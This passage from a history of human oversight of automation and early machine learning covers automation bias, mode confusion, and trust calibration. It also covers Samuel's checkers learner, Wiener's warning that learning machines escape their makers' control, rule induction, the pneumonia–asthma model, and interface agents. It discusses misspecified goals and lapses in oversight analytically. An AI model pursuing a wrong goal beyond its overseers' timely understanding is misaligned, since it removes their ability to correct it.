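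Professional pilots also followed faulty automation. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire.

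Researchers often call the poor monitoring behind such errors "complacency," but an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) suggests that the cause is competition for attention rather than laziness. People monitoring a consistently reliable system missed many of its failures when they also had other tasks, but not when monitoring was their only job. Looking more often may not be enough. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Dietrich Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways in which people come to follow wrong advice: they do not check all the evidence, they see that it contradicts the aid but discount it, or they look at the contradictory reading but fail to take it in. A record of what an overseer opened or looked at could reveal only the first of these.

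### Losing track of the machine's mode

Supervisors must also know what the machine is currently doing, because many machines respond differently depending on their mode. Janssen and colleagues give the example of a car with both ordinary and adaptive cruise control. Only adaptive cruise control is meant to slow the car for traffic ahead, so a driver who confuses the two may wait for the car to brake when it will not.

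An airliner's flight management system has many modes, and it can switch between them without a command from the pilot. If the pilot orders too steep a climb, for example, the system changes mode to keep a safe speed. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well 20 airline pilots could keep track of the modes. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on the Boeing 737-300. Each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco while an instructor introduced problems and asked questions.

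Just before take-off, the pilots had to explain how they would abandon it at 40 knots. The autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, pushes the throttles forward during the take-off run. Below 64 knots, it pushes them forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to switch it off. Sixteen of the 20 pilots described a procedure without this step. When asked directly about the missing step, three of them realised they had left it out, and two said they would hold the throttles back by hand "just in case".

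Later in the flight, seven pilots knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once it was guiding the descent. If a controller had ordered an immediate turn to avoid another aircraft, they would have had no time to experiment. Sarter and Woods also cut off the radio signal that guided the aircraft down. The only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared, and some pilots looking straight at the display took several minutes to notice.

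The pilots had little trouble with routine tasks such as changing a route. After entering new settings, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But on most tasks the two groups differed little, probably because the difficult situations rarely came up in service, so pilots had few chances to discover what they had misunderstood. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

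Sarter and Woods chose situations likely to expose problems that pilots had reported earlier, so their percentages do not measure how often pilots make such errors in service. The pilots also only described the abandoned take-off. If they had performed it, some might have felt the throttles move and reacted correctly. Even so, real accidents may have involved the same kind of confusion. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but been in the wrong mode and ordered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, several times as steep.

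### Trust that fits the machine's ability

Relying too little on a machine can also do harm. Janssen and colleagues recount how Parasuraman and Victor Riley in 1997 distinguished misuse, or relying on automation too much, from disuse, or relying on it too little. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, since people who have heard many of them may ignore a real alarm.

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), the engineers John Lee and Katrina See proposed that designers aim for trust that matches what a system can do, rather than as much trust as possible. They defined trust as the attitude that a system will help someone achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, so a pilot who distrusts an autopilot may still use it because she is too busy to fly by hand.

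Lee and See described the match between people's trust and a system's ability in three ways. Calibration is how closely trust matches ability. Resolution is how much a difference in ability changes people's trust. Specificity is whether people trust particular parts of the system, at particular times, instead of forming one opinion of the whole. People can base their trust on how the system has performed, how it works and what its designers meant it for. Lee and See therefore recommended showing past performance and making the system's workings simple enough to understand, much as Bainbridge had.

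Their account helps explain Skitka's results. The students' general opinion of the aid was, if anything, slightly too low, yet they followed two-thirds of its false instructions. Someone who knows that an aid is right 94 per cent of the time still can't tell which instructions are wrong. To do that, the students had to check the gauges each time or know in which situations the aid tended to fail. Showing them an accurate reliability figure on the screen would probably not have been enough to prevent their errors.

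Lee and See's standard is also hard to meet. The operator, and sometimes the designer, may not know how well a system handles unusual cases. People learn its limits mainly by seeing it fail, and a reliable machine seldom fails. Training with deliberate failures can help, but it only prepares people for failures that the trainers have thought of.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Together, Bainbridge's argument and the experiments suggest that more automation improves routine work but leaves people less able to cope when the automation fails. Wickens sets out this trade-off in a contribution to Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*. He uses "degree of automation" to combine level and stage, so a system has a higher degree if it has more authority or automates later stages, such as deciding and acting. His example of the trade-off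 is Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft and did not recover, killing all 228 people aboard.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the trade-off in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Performance during failures dropped most when systems moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

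In one of the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people had trouble returning to manual work only after using the most automated of three aids, but they tended to follow wrong advice whichever aid they had. Keeping people involved through a medium degree of automation may therefore protect their ability to take over without making them better at noticing errors.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that results from simple laboratory tasks would apply to complex workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they reported that they did not find the predicted trade-off among experienced nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator. This may be because nuclear operators know their plant, work in crews and regularly practise for emergencies, whereas laboratory subjects are often students who learned the task that day.

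Wickens, Onnasch and their colleagues replied that the control-room study was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. A proper test needs automation that fails in a way operators must handle, and enough crews to detect a moderate difference. Enough crews are hard to get because licensed operators are scarce and simulator time is expensive. Finding no effect under these limits does not show that there is none. The effect may still be larger or smaller in a control room than in the meta-analysis, because few of the meta-analysis's subjects resembled control-room operators.

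Wickens had already accepted that the trade-off was not inevitable. In his 2013 contribution to Hancock and colleagues, he cited a study in which he and others found that a higher degree of automation did not necessarily lead to worse responses to failure. He suggested that clear displays and training in how the automation works, including practice with unexpected events, might help people respond well. The evidence suggests that people with little training are likely to take over poorly when a highly automated system fails, and that this is a risk to test for in expert teams. There is not enough evidence for a fixed rule about how much worse each added level of automation will make a failure.

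### Levels as a guide to design

In a 2018 article, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether designers should keep using levels-of-automation models at all, because the evidence for them represented real work so poorly. Sidney Dekker and Woods had argued in 2002 that lists and scales of this kind rest on a mistaken idea of substitution, in which a machine takes over part of a job and leaves the rest unchanged. The 737 pilots, for example, had less flying to do, but they also had new work, such as programming the flight computer, keeping track of its modes and predicting what it would do next.

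A level of automation also leaves out many design decisions. Two flight computers with the same authority over the aircraft would have the same level, even if one announced every mode change clearly and the other only removed a symbol from the screen. Sarter and Woods's results suggest that this difference could determine whether a pilot notices a problem in time.

Endsley defended levels of automation in *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design* (2018). Designers have to decide how much a machine does by itself, and her experiments had shown that the choice affects both people's awareness and how they take over from the machine. This is a good reason to keep levels as one part of a design, alongside displays and training. But the scale is not a method for choosing the right level, because the best choice in the 1999 experiment depended on the part of the task and on whether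 the automation was working.

An accident involving the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, shows how much a level of automation can leave unsettled about what operators should do. In July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany. The crew of a Russian airliner received a TCAS instruction to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The other aircraft, a cargo plane, was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. The two collided, and all 71 people aboard both aircraft died. At level 4 the system recommends and the crew decides, but the Russian crew also needed a clear rule for what to do when TCAS and a controller gave opposite instructions. Investigators found that the existing rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

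## How machines began to derive rules from examples

The autopilots and warning systems that confused pilots still followed rules engineers had written. A pilot might not know why a mode had changed, but someone at the manufacturer could look up the reason. A program that adjusts itself from experience may follow a rule that nobody wrote. In 1960, before there were any expert systems, researchers were arguing about whether people could control such programs.

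### Samuel's checkers program

The argument began with a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, had worked on it for years in his spare time. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer in eight or ten hours of machine time.

The program chose a move by looking ahead. It went through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on, at least three moves deep in the opening, and scored the positions it reached. It then assumed that the opponent would always make the move that was worst for it, and picked the best result it could count on. In simplified form, the score was a weighted sum:

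score = piece advantage + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

Each *f* is a feature of the position, such as how freely one side can move compared with the other, and each *w* is that feature's weight. Samuel wrote 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. The program had to learn which features mattered, how much, and whether each was good or bad.

The program learned by comparing the score it had given a position on its previous turn with the score it got by looking ahead from the position it now faced. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to features that had counted in the position's favour and less to those that had counted against it. It also replaced any feature that had repeatedly proved the least useful with one from a reserve list. It practised by playing against itself, with one version, Alpha, changing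 its weights during a game while the other, Beta, kept the same ones. If Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta. After Alpha had lost about three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha had settled on a poor way of playing.

People still supplied much of the knowledge. Samuel had not managed to define some of the concepts that checkers experts seemed to use, so the program could not use them. He had also found no satisfactory way for it to invent its own features. He fixed the term for piece advantage by hand because it set the program's goal. With the sign of that term reversed, the program would have tried to lose its pieces, and learning would have made it better at losing them. Without the term, it could have made its two scores agree perfectly by basing them on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board.

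Samuel could inspect what the program had learned because it regularly printed its 12 leading features with figures for each. During the first 28 practice games, at least 20 different features reached the top of the list, and two of them returned with the opposite sign. The program was also learning the wrong lessons from its opponents' bad moves. Samuel changed the procedure, and Alpha lost four of the next 28 games, down from 12 in the first 28. The two series are not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's weights during part of the second. The printouts could show Samuel that something was wrong, but they did not include the reasons for the weights, so he had to work out the cause himself.

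Observers soon overrated the program. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes a later analysis by Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote a much stronger checkers program. Schaeffer found that Nealey had turned a drawn game into a losing one with an elementary mistake, and had then missed a blunder by Samuel's program. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship, four against each, yet many people believed for decades that computers had mastered checkers.

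### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) used the checkers program to argue against the common, reassuring belief that a machine could produce only what its makers had put into it, and that they could therefore always step in and change what it did.

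Wiener accepted that people could probably understand any machine eventually, but he worried about how long this would take. A machine that works much faster than its makers may finish a task before they understand how it is doing it, so their criticism may come too late. Learning makes this worse, because the designer no longer knows many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. Wiener also argued that the power to stop a machine is not enough if its owner lacks the information to know when to use it. He compared such an owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he does not feel the position of his body. For example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

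If people cannot intervene in time, the goal they give the machine has to be right from the start. Wiener warned that they had better be sure it is "the purpose which we really desire". A machine trained on war games, for instance, might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. According to a passage in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Malfunctions aside, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that the technology was neither a myth nor a threat to man.

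Samuel and Wiener could both be right, since Samuel was explaining where a machine's aims come from and Wiener was asking whether people can find out in time what those aims lead to. A literal-minded machine with no will of its own is exactly what Wiener feared. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports Samuel's explanation of why his program beat him. The program used no methods beyond human understanding, but in a few seconds it did an analysis that would take a person years. Samuel meant this as reassurance, but it also describes the difference in speed that worried Wiener. Samuel's remark about reversing the sign of piece advantage similarly shows how a learning program can get steadily better at the wrong task.

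Wiener overstated his case too. He wrote that learning machines "most definitely escape" the completely effective control of their makers, and his evidence was that Samuel's checkers program could beat Samuel. But Samuel could stop the program, read its weights and restore an earlier version, with nothing at stake while he did so. Supervising it was easy because he could pause a game for as long as he needed, which is impossible in a war and possible only briefly in a factory.

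Neither Wiener nor Samuel changed his mind. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener again used Samuel's program as an example of a machine that learns from experience. In comments on Wiener's work that he drafted long after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". However, few learning machines controlled anything important in 1981, so their record could not show whether those fears were justified.

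### Rules from cases instead of interviews

Samuel's program learned numbers, which suited a game but would have been hard to add to a knowledge base made of rules. In the 1970s, researchers began to write programs that learned rules instead. This approach, called rule induction, offered a way around the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. An expert who struggles to explain how he makes decisions can usually still make them, and a program can look for rules in those decisions.

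Meta-DENDRAL, the companion program to DENDRAL, derived chemistry rules from examples. A mass spectrometer breaks up molecules and records the masses of the fragments, and DENDRAL needed rules about which bonds break. Chemists gave Meta-DENDRAL a set of molecules with known structures and the measurements for each. The program first listed the breaks that could explain each fragment. It then searched for rules, starting with very general ones and adding details about the neighbouring atoms as long as this improved the fit. Finally, it merged overlapping rules and removed or tightened those that predicted fragments which did not appear. Chemists kept the search manageable by ruling out unlikely events, such as a double bond breaking.

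The program rediscovered known rules for some families of molecules and found new ones for three related groups of steroids. The team published the new rules in a chemistry journal in 1976. The rules were statements about atoms and bonds, so chemists could judge them as they would a colleague's proposal.

Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky at the University of Illinois compared induction directly with interviews. For *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980), they built two sets of rules for diagnosing 15 diseases of soybean plants. They got one set by interviewing a plant pathologist. The other came from a program called AQ11, which took a case of one disease, looked for a general description that fitted it but no case of any other disease, set aside the cases this description covered, and repeated the process with those that remained. One of the learned rules reads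 roughly as follows:

> If the leaves are normal, the stem is abnormal, and there are brown cankers on the stem below the soil line, then the disease is *Rhizoctonia* root rot.

The data set contained 630 diagnosed cases of plant disease, each described by 35 features such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves. AQ11 learned its rules from 290 of them, and those rules and an expert's were then tested on the other 340. The learned rules ranked the correct disease first in 97.6 per cent of cases and the expert's rules in 71.8 per cent, or about 8 errors against 96.

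The study compared the program's rules with the rules the pathologist had managed to state, not with his own diagnoses, which might have been much better. The large difference therefore fits Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge. The study also covered only one expert and one crop, and its test cases came from the same collection as the training cases, so it could not show how either set of rules would perform on a new disease or in a region with different weather. Induction had reduced the interviewing, but specialists still had to supply the diagnoses the program learned from and choose the features that described each plant.

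### One step of ID3

Ross Quinlan, an Australian computer scientist, developed the best-known induction program of the period, ID3, in the late 1970s. Donald Michie had challenged him to find rules for deciding whether certain chess endgames were lost. ID3 produces a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a conclusion. Quinlan describes the method in *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986).

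The program has to decide which question to ask first. Suppose it has eight plants, of which four are diseased. ID3 measures its uncertainty about a plant in bits. If a proportion *p* of the plants are diseased, the uncertainty is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

With half the plants diseased, this is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. If all or none of the plants were diseased, it would be 0.

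Now suppose the program considers asking whether the stem is discoloured. Four plants have discoloured stems, and three of these are diseased. Of the four with normal stems, one is diseased. Each group is split 3 to 1, so the uncertainty in each is

−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.811 bits

The two groups are the same size, so the average is also 0.811. The question reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.811, a gain of 0.189.

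ID3 does the same calculation for every other possible question. If two of the plants have spotted leaves and both are diseased, while two of the other six are diseased, the spotted group has no uncertainty left and the other group has 0.918 bits. Weighted by size, the average is 6/8 × 0.918 = 0.689, so the gain is 0.311. ID3 would therefore split the plants by leaf spots first, then repeat the process for the six without spots until every group contained only diseased or only healthy plants, or no useful questions remained.

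A small decision tree is easy to read. Each path from the first question to a conclusion is an if-then rule, and someone who doubts a conclusion can check the few answers that led to it. A grower who knew that leaf spots were harmless in that variety could find exactly where the tree was wrong.

But trees grow quickly, because each extra level of yes-or-no questions can double the number of conclusions. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 conclusions. Mistakes in the data make trees larger still, because the program adds questions to fit misdiagnosed plants. The measure of gain can also favour useless questions. If each plant had a serial number, asking for it would remove all uncertainty about these eight plants but wouldn't help diagnose a ninth. Quinlan corrected for this by penalising questions with many possible answers, and he and others developed ways to prune branches that rested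 on too little evidence.

Pruning does not help when the subject itself is complicated. Quinlan reports that a correct tree for one chess endgame had about 150 nodes, counting both questions and conclusions. A player could follow a single position through it, but would have trouble understanding the tree as a whole or judging whether it was right. Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett, who worked with Michie in Edinburgh, therefore had an expert divide an endgame into smaller problems and used induction to grow a separate tree for each. This kept the trees small enough to read, but somebody again had to get the structure of the subject from an expert.

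### Michie's human window

Michie promoted rule induction energetically, and a company he helped to found sold software for it. He also argued that accurate rules were not enough if people could not follow them. His usual examples came from chess endgames. One program might store the correct move for every position in an enormous table, while another stored almost nothing and calculated each move by searching ahead. Both might play perfectly, but a person could neither memorise the table nor do the search mentally. Michie used the term "human window" for the range between these extremes, where knowledge is compact enough to remember and simple enough to apply. He wanted the knowledge in programs that people depended on to stay within this window, even if that made the programs less efficient.

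Michie had practical reasons for wanting people to understand their machines. *Mismatch Between Machine Representations and Human Concepts* (1983), a report he wrote with Danny Kopec for the European Commission, discussed several automated systems whose operators could not follow what the machines were doing. At a Dutch steel mill, operators who did not fully understand the control programs stood back until something was obviously wrong and then intervened too late. Output fell below that of mills that used traditional methods. These programs had not learned from examples, so the case supports Michie's point about understanding but does not show that learned rules are especially dangerous. Bainbridge reached much the same conclusion about process plants, also in 1983.

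In 1988 Michie proposed three increasingly strict criteria for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if it uses data to improve its performance on later data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also be able to state what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. The ultra-strong criterion also requires that people can use these statements to do the task better themselves.

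By this standard, Samuel's program was a weak learner with a few features of a strong one. It printed its weights, but players could make little use of them. AlphaZero, which much later learned chess only from games against itself, is a weak learner however well it plays. A small ID3 tree is strong and may be ultra-strong, but researchers have to test the latter on people, because a rule may look clear and still not help someone applying it.

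Tests of this kind were rare for a long time. Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues ran one for *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). Their participants could not work out a relational concept (being someone's grandparent is a familiar example) from examples, but could apply it correctly once they had seen the definition a program had learned. The experiment shows that a program can reach the highest grade, but because the concepts were small and artificial, it does not show how often a program for medicine or engineering would do so.

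Michie's grades describe how useful learned knowledge is to people, but an overseer also needs to find mistakes in it, and neither the strong nor the ultra-strong criterion guarantees that they can. People can learn and apply a clear rule that is wrong, and their performance may even improve if the rule happens to work on the test cases.

### The pneumonia model and the patients with asthma

This happened with a model for pneumonia patients in the 1990s. Doctors have to decide whether to admit a pneumonia patient to hospital or send them home, and a reliable estimate of the risk of death would help. Gregory Cooper and colleagues compared eight ways of learning such estimates in *An Evaluation of Machine-Learning Methods for Predicting Pneumonia Mortality* (1997). They trained each model on data from 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352.

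*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a project in which one method learned rules from patient data. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew this was not a reason to send them home, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana had trained a neural network on the same data, but its predictions came from large numbers of learned weights, none of which had a meaning that a doctor could check.

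Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals treated them as urgent cases and often admitted them directly to intensive care, where the treatment was effective. The records showed how patients had done with the care they received, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care. If a hospital had used the model to choose whom to send home, it might have withheld the treatment that made patients with asthma appear low-risk.

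Testing the model on more patients would not have exposed the problem. The test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care, so a model that predicted fewer deaths among those with asthma was correct and scored higher. Cooper and colleagues measured how many patients died among those a model predicted would survive, and the error rates of the eight models were all within one percentage point of each other. The neural network was clearly ahead on another measure, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Caruana and colleagues report a score of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Neither measure could show whether a pattern was caused by the disease or by the treatment.

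The team decided that the neural network was too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but the rules had revealed that problem by luck, and the network might have learned others that the rules had not revealed.

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a different kind of readable model. It calculates a patient's risk by adding up separate contributions from each feature, such as age or blood pressure, and from some pairs of features. Doctors can view each contribution as a graph and correct it directly, without retraining the rest of the model. The model again gave a lower risk to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. It scored 0.858, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines too many decision trees for anyone to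 follow, so in this case a readable model did not mean a less accurate one. However, the data already described each patient by 46 features with medical names, and the result may not carry over to X-rays or text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself.

The asthma case shows that a high test score is not enough to make a model safe to act on, and that experts can find a dangerous pattern by reading a model. People often cite it as an argument against opaque models, but it does not show that they learn worse patterns, because the readable models had learned the same one. Doctors noticed the error because they already knew that asthma was dangerous. The rule did not explain the error, so they also had to know how hospitals treat such patients to find the cause. They might have accepted an equally false rule about something less familiar.

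Researchers could also have found the problem without a readable model, by changing only the asthma entry in a patient's record and seeing whether the neural network's estimate went down. But somebody would first have had to suspect asthma, because the 46 features and their combinations were far too many to check them all.

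## How people taught and corrected learning software

The doctors who recognised the asthma rule as dangerous could tell the researchers who had built the model. When learning programs began to reach office workers and home users in the 1990s, these users had no one to report problems to. If an email program learned to do something wrong, its user had to notice and correct it herself, usually in the middle of other work.

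### Interface agents

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Laboratory, worked on interface agents. These programs ran alongside an ordinary application, learned one person's habits and offered to do some of the work. They were much narrower than today's AI agents and did not use language models. In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) describe one agent for email and one for scheduling meetings.

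Some earlier designers had users write the rules for such assistants. This took effort and skill, and users had to update the rules as their habits changed. Others had a knowledge engineer enter facts about the application and its users, which took a huge amount of work and gave everyone the same assistant. Maes and Kozierok instead designed agents that started with very little knowledge and learned from the user's own actions. They expected this to work only where users repeat the same actions and those actions differ from user to user.

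The email agent recorded what the user did with each message, along with features such as the sender and the words in the subject line. When a new message arrived, the agent found the most similar ones in its memory, perhaps five, and predicted an action from what the user had done with them, giving the closest matches the most weight. When judging similarity, it gave more weight to features that had often gone with a particular action in the past.

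The agent calculated a confidence level for each prediction. Suppose the user saved four of the five most similar messages and deleted the fifth. The nearest saved message is at a distance of 0.2 from the new one, where a smaller number means more similar, and the deleted one is at 0.5. The agent divides each distance by the number of messages in that group, which gives 0.05 and 0.5, and the confidence is

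1 − 0.05/0.5 = 0.9

If some of the five messages were too far away to be useful, the agent reduced this figure in proportion.

The user set two confidence thresholds. Above the lower one, called "tell-me", the agent suggested the action. Above the higher one, called "do-it", it acted without asking and added the action to a report the user could read at any time. Each type of action had its own thresholds, so a user could require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same program might be at level 5 for one message and level 8 for the next.

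Users could correct the agent by ignoring a suggestion and doing something else, or by marking an action in the report as one not to repeat. They could also teach it in advance, for example by making up a message with only the sender filled in and dragging it to a folder. The agent explained a suggestion by displaying the earlier situations it had matched. These explanations needed no technical vocabulary because they came from the user's own actions, but they were harder to act on than MYCIN's. Experts could change a faulty rule in MYCIN, whereas a correction to the agent often just added one example to its memory, so the same mistake might recur until newer examples outweighed the old ones.

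Maes and Kozierok tested seven scheduling agents with simulated users on several months of meetings. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. The thresholds depend on wrong predictions having low confidence, because an agent will act on a wrong prediction if its confidence is high. Maes and Kozierok expected their agents to take longer to learn from real people, who are less consistent than simulated users.

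### Control or delegation

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, promoted the main alternative. In 1982 he coined the term "direct manipulation" for programs in which users point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it. He and Maes debated the two approaches at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

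Shneiderman argued that people can take responsibility for a program's results only if they can predict and control what it does. He also thought that designers made too little use of people's eyesight. He demonstrated a program that plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders as points on a chart, by age and by the number of days until a decision on treatment. The rules required a decision within 25 days, and the chart made it obvious that many had taken longer. Some unexpected lines of points looked like a bug but turned out to be young people picked up together in drug raids. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that a person can see in a tenth of a second. If he was right, people who delegate a search to an agent may never learn about other patterns they could have found themselves.

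Maes replied that his approach suited trained users with well-organised data. The web was disorganised and constantly changing, and most of its users had no training. People with too much to do delegate, even though they lose control of the details. She said she would not want to repair her own car, even if it had a perfect interface for doing so. Kasbah, one of her laboratory's programs, bought and sold second-hand goods for its users. To avoid spending time haggling over ten dollars, a student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and lower the price only towards the end of two months.

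Maes accepted that people who delegate a task do not learn to do it, and thought this was fine as long as help was always available. The operators Bainbridge described could not count on such help, because they had to take over when the automation failed.

Shneiderman and Maes ended up closer than their titles suggest. Shneiderman accepted adaptive methods "below the table", where they do not make the visible program less predictable, just as a car engine adjusts itself while the pedals keep working the same way. Maes insisted that agents add to direct manipulation rather than replace it, and that users must be able to understand and bypass them. Asked about cockpits and medical systems, she said she worked on problems where mistakes do little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. Shneiderman answered that operators who cannot predict an automatic system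 will switch it off in an emergency. Some do, but the pilots who acted on a false fire warning trusted the system too much.

Maes had also suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Someone used this camera to photograph the debate, and most of his pictures came out blurred because he did not know that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman held himself partly responsible for not explaining this, along with the photographer and perhaps the manufacturer, whose design gave too little feedback.

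Shneiderman ended by asking for studies of real users doing real tasks, but neither he nor Maes presented an experiment comparing their approaches. *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities* (Lieberman, 2009) explains that such experiments are difficult because a learning program may need weeks with one person before it is useful, so a short test favours conventional software. Lieberman, who had built one of the agents Maes described, also thought Shneiderman asked for too much predictability. Few people can predict exactly where Microsoft Word will put a picture, and Lieberman argued that users of complex programs mainly need reasonable behaviour. Reasonable behaviour may be enough when a program places a picture, which the user can see and move, but it is a weaker safeguard when the user cannot see what the program does.

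### When to act, ask or wait

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, wanted to combine the two approaches in mixed-initiative designs, where either the person or the program may take the next step. The program needs a way to determine when a step is worth taking. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives twelve design principles and a rule for deciding this based on probabilities and possible drawbacks.

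His example was LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want her calendar. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing. It had learned to make these estimates from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from its user.

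Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal in question. If the program acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*. If it does nothing, it misses a chance to help with probability *p*. Acting is therefore better when

(1 − *p*) × cost of a wrong action < *p* × cost of a missed action

which is the same as saying that *p* must be greater than

cost of a wrong action ÷ (cost of a wrong action + cost of a missed action)

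If a wrong action has a loss of 1 and a missed one has a loss of 0.6, the probability threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 0.6) = 0.625. At a probability of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.3 for acting and 0.42 for waiting, so the program should act. At 0.5, the expected losses are 0.5 and 0.3, so it should wait.

The threshold for acting depends on the user's situation. It is higher when someone is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted calendar window is then worse, and lower when someone is in a hurry, because a missed action is then worse.

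The program can also ask the user first, as an AI agent does with an approval prompt. A question is usually worse for the user than a correct action but better than a wrong one. Suppose asking carries a penalty of 0.2 when the user does not have the goal and 0.1 when she does. With the other penalties unchanged, the program should do nothing when the probability that she has the goal is below about 0.29, ask when it is between 0.29 and 0.89, and act without asking only when it is above 0.89, compared with 0.625 when asking was not an option.

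Maes's users had to choose their thresholds by judgement. Horvitz showed how to calculate them, though LookOut also let users set them directly. The calculation only helps if the probabilities are accurate. If LookOut assigned a 90 per cent probability to goals that users had only 60 per cent of the time, it would act when it should have asked. The calculation also has to reflect how bad the user, not someone else, considers each bad outcome. A company that wants people to use a new feature has a reason to underestimate how much interruptions bother them.

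Horvitz also tried to limit the trouble caused by wrong guesses. If LookOut could not identify the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. It waited before offering help, because data from several users showed that people wanted more time with longer messages. It withdrew offers that got no response. Horvitz did not report whether people scheduled meetings faster or more accurately with LookOut.

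### What the Office Assistant left out

Horvitz had already seen what happened to a product without such a rule. In 1993 he and his colleagues had started Lumière, a project to work out what help users of Microsoft's Excel spreadsheet needed. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how they first tested whether people could work this out. Volunteers did spreadsheet tasks while Excel experts in another room watched a copy of their screen and typed advice, which the volunteers thought came from an experimental program.

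The experts could work out what the volunteers were trying to do, but they found it difficult and were usually uncertain. Their bad advice did harm. The volunteers took it seriously despite the warning that the system was experimental, and often began trying the features it mentioned. The experts then thought they had guessed correctly and gave more advice of the same kind. With experience they became more cautious and began using phrases such as "if you are trying to". A program that learns from how people respond to its suggestions can make the same mistake, because its own advice causes some of the behaviour it learns from.

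Lumière used a belief network, the kind of model Shortliffe came to prefer to certainty factors. It estimated what help the user needed, and how likely she was to welcome it, from signs such as a sudden pause, a search through several menus or an action she had just undone.

According to Horvitz's project page, *Lumiere Project*, the researchers wanted this help to appear in a small window that did not interrupt typing and would disappear with a brief apology if the user ignored it. A slider next to the advice, marked from "bother me less" to "bother me more", changed the threshold for offering help.

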